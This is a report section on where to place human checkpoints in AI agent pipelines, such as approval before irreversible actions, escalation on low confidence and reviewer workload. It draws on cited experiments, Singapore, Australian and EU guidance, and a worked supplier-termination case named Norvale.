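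### Checking before an irreversible act

Someone can still stop a pipeline before it sends a payment, deletes a file or ends a contract, but afterwards *r* may be close to zero. A check just before the action also covers every stage, including a final agent that weighs accurate facts badly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how builders equip agents, distinguishes approval before an action from review afterwards. Review afterwards is usually enough for changes that are easy to undo, such as an edit to a draft.

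The drawback of a final check is that errors have had the most time to change form. In the 1,000-run example, giving the checker the sources raised the number of errors found after writing from 44 to 87. Without the sources, a final approver can judge little more than whether the recommendation sounds sensible.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) shows that people need different evidence to find different kinds of error. In one task, an agent read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old ones before adding more. This was hard to see in the final spreadsheet, but a diagram of the workflow showed the missing link between the two steps. In another task, the agent treated a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. The diagram helped little there because every step was in order and the mistake was in the content. A reviewer of the Norvale decision would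 likewise need both the accounts and a record of what the agents did.

### Asking only about uncertain cases

A pipeline can also run by itself and call a person when an agent fails repeatedly or reports low confidence, which saves a lot of time. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model crafted objects in a game and could ask an expert for help. When it was making a stone pickaxe, letting it fail three times instead of once before asking cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%.

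Waiting longer to call for help made little difference with an easier object, a wooden sword, and the agent succeeded every time until the limit rose above five failures. On the harder task, waiting too long made the agent more likely to reach a state it couldn't recover from. The best moment to call for help therefore depends on how quickly mistakes become permanent.

In customer service, a comparable setting, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that letting staff step in on their own initiative helped mainly because they did so earlier, when customers were less upset. The researchers suggest that staff put in more effort because the conversations still seemed recoverable.

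Escalation works for problems that an agent or a program can recognise, such as a missing file, a failed tool or a disagreement between two sources, but not for an error that looks like a success, such as the confident Norvale recommendation. If the pipeline had escalated any doubt stated at any stage, the manager would still have been called, because the retrieval agent had given a warning.

Builders can combine several rules for placing checkpoints. *meta-pipe* (2026), another pipeline for scientific reviews, has ten stages and five human decision points. People set the question and the criteria for including studies, settle disagreements about which studies qualify, choose the type of analysis, assess the quality of the evidence, and interpret the results. These decisions include an early check, an escalation and a final judgment, each at a point that calls for expertise.

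### Experiments that vary when people step in

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of checkpoint timing. Its 48 participants supervised simulated agents that took 8 to 16 steps to fill a shopping cart, edit images or play a cooking game. In some runs participants confirmed the work only at the end, and in others they also confirmed it at intermediate points. When they found something wrong, they looked for the first mistake, and the agent redid everything from there.

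The researchers used dynamic programming to choose the intermediate points, as Lindsay and Bishop had done for factories. The program weighed the time needed for each confirmation against the expected time for finding an error and redoing the work, based on how often the agent made mistakes and how long each step took.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. The effect depended on where the error was. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with a middle error 2% less, and those with a late error 4.5% more. The cooking game, which had 16 steps of about 10 seconds each, shows why. If someone finds an error from step 2 only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it redoes three, which takes 30 seconds. If the error is at step 15, the agent redoes two steps either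 way, so the earlier checks only add time.

However, the experiment measured speed, so it doesn't show whether people would catch more errors. Six of every seven runs contained a mistake, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. The researchers' program also treats whatever a person confirms as correct, but in their preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs.

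In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared two versions of a pipeline for social science research, running each 100 times. Agents did everything in the first version. In the second, people approved the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed programs instead of the model processed data and computed statistics. Critical failures fell from 72% to 16%. A further 80 runs suggested that the human approvals and the fixed programs each helped, but the researchers did not move the three approval points or test them separately.

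Two of those approvals came before anyone could see the results, which kept people from picking a method for its attractive results. The value formula leaves out this benefit. Still, in 35% of the runs with human approval, the method fell short of the expert reviewers' standard for causal claims.

Zhu and colleagues also derive how much of a supervisor's effort should go to a checkpoint on one agent's work, with the rest going to general supervision. In their model, the best share is

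ln(*χnψ*₁/*ψ*₂) / *ψ*₁

where *n* is the number of alternatives the agent produces, *χ* measures how similar they are in quality, and *ψ*₁ and *ψ*₂ measure how productive effort is at the checkpoint and in general supervision. With *χ* = 1, *n* = 2, *ψ*₁ = 2 and *ψ*₂ = 1, the checkpoint should get 69% of the effort. If general supervision were four times as productive, it should get none. The experiment did not estimate these quantities, so the formula supports little more than the sensible idea that some stages need no checkpoint of their own.

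More human involvement can also do harm. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that combine agents and people, identified 13 tasks that the systems completed at one level of human involvement but failed at a higher one, after people intervened too early or gave redundant and distracting input. No one seems to have published an experiment that moves one human checkpoint through the stages of a pipeline and counts the wrong decisions that remain, so any rule about the best position rests on separate evidence about detection, repair and cost.

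### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* ties human approval to actions instead of stages. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which released the current version in May 2026, suggests asking for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price.

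One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent. By default it can read files without permission, but it must ask before it changes them, runs commands or contacts outside services. Permission to edit files lasts for one session. If a command resembles one that the user has already approved but looks riskier, CodeBuddy asks again.

IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short, without long logs or raw data, and including useful details like a confidence score. For Norvale, a request that followed this advice could include "Confidence: high" but omit the accounts. A short request with a link to the source, the date of the accounts and any unresolved warning would be safer. To detect careless approval, IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who respond very quickly or rarely object, though testing reviewers with planted errors gives stronger evidence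 than either sign.

Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 analysis for the Australian government, deliberately offer options for a company to weigh rather than prescribing particular controls. They pay more attention than IMDA does to how much a reviewer can handle. A company could set a maximum workload for each reviewer and slow or pause low-priority agents when the queue grows too long. Automatic rules could approve low-risk, reversible actions and leave the irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain ones to people. Reviewers would also need the power to stop a process or reverse its actions. To test reviewers, a company could compare what they catch under their normal workload with what a careful, unhurried review finds.

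Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't specify where in a pipeline they should step in.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. A system that ranks job applicants would have to comply. Reviewing a company's suppliers is not on the list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the Norvale pipeline even after those dates.

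### Where to check the Norvale decision

The table applies the placement rules to two errors in the Norvale case: the accounts were outdated, and a clerk left a zero off the debt limit. "Visible" means the reviewer would have the evidence, though a tired or trusting reviewer could still miss it.

| When a person checks | Outdated accounts | Wrong debt limit |
|---|---|---|
| After retrieval | Visible | Hidden |
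| After the summary, with the retrieval agent's message | Visible | Hidden |
| Before ending the contract, with only the recommendation | Hidden | Hidden |
| Before ending the contract, with the accounts, the register and the final agent's instructions | Visible | Visible |
| Only if the final agent reports low confidence | Never checked | Never checked |

The purchasing department should therefore put its main human checkpoint just before the notice goes to Norvale. The manager should receive the recommendation with the accounts, the register's list of filings, the rules that the final agent applied, and every warning from an earlier stage, but should look up the latest profit before reading any of this. The manager also needs the authority to refuse the recommendation and send the case back to the retrieval agent, so that the later stages start again from the right accounts.

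Two automatic measures would catch many mistakes sooner. The first is a check after retrieval that compares the year of the accounts with that of the newest filing on the register, and alerts a person if it can't resolve a mismatch. The second is to include the financial year and the retrieval agent's original message in the handoff to the analyst. Either measure might have kept the bad recommendation from reaching the purchasing manager.

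Advice to keep a supplier can be wrong too, but the company can usually reconsider it later, so checking a random sample is enough. Suppose the pipeline reviews 1,000 suppliers a year and recommends dropping 40. At 15 minutes each, checking all 40 takes 10 hours, and checking a random tenth of the other 960 takes 24 hours. Checking every recommendation would take 250 hours, and the manager might notice very little by the end of a long day of approvals.
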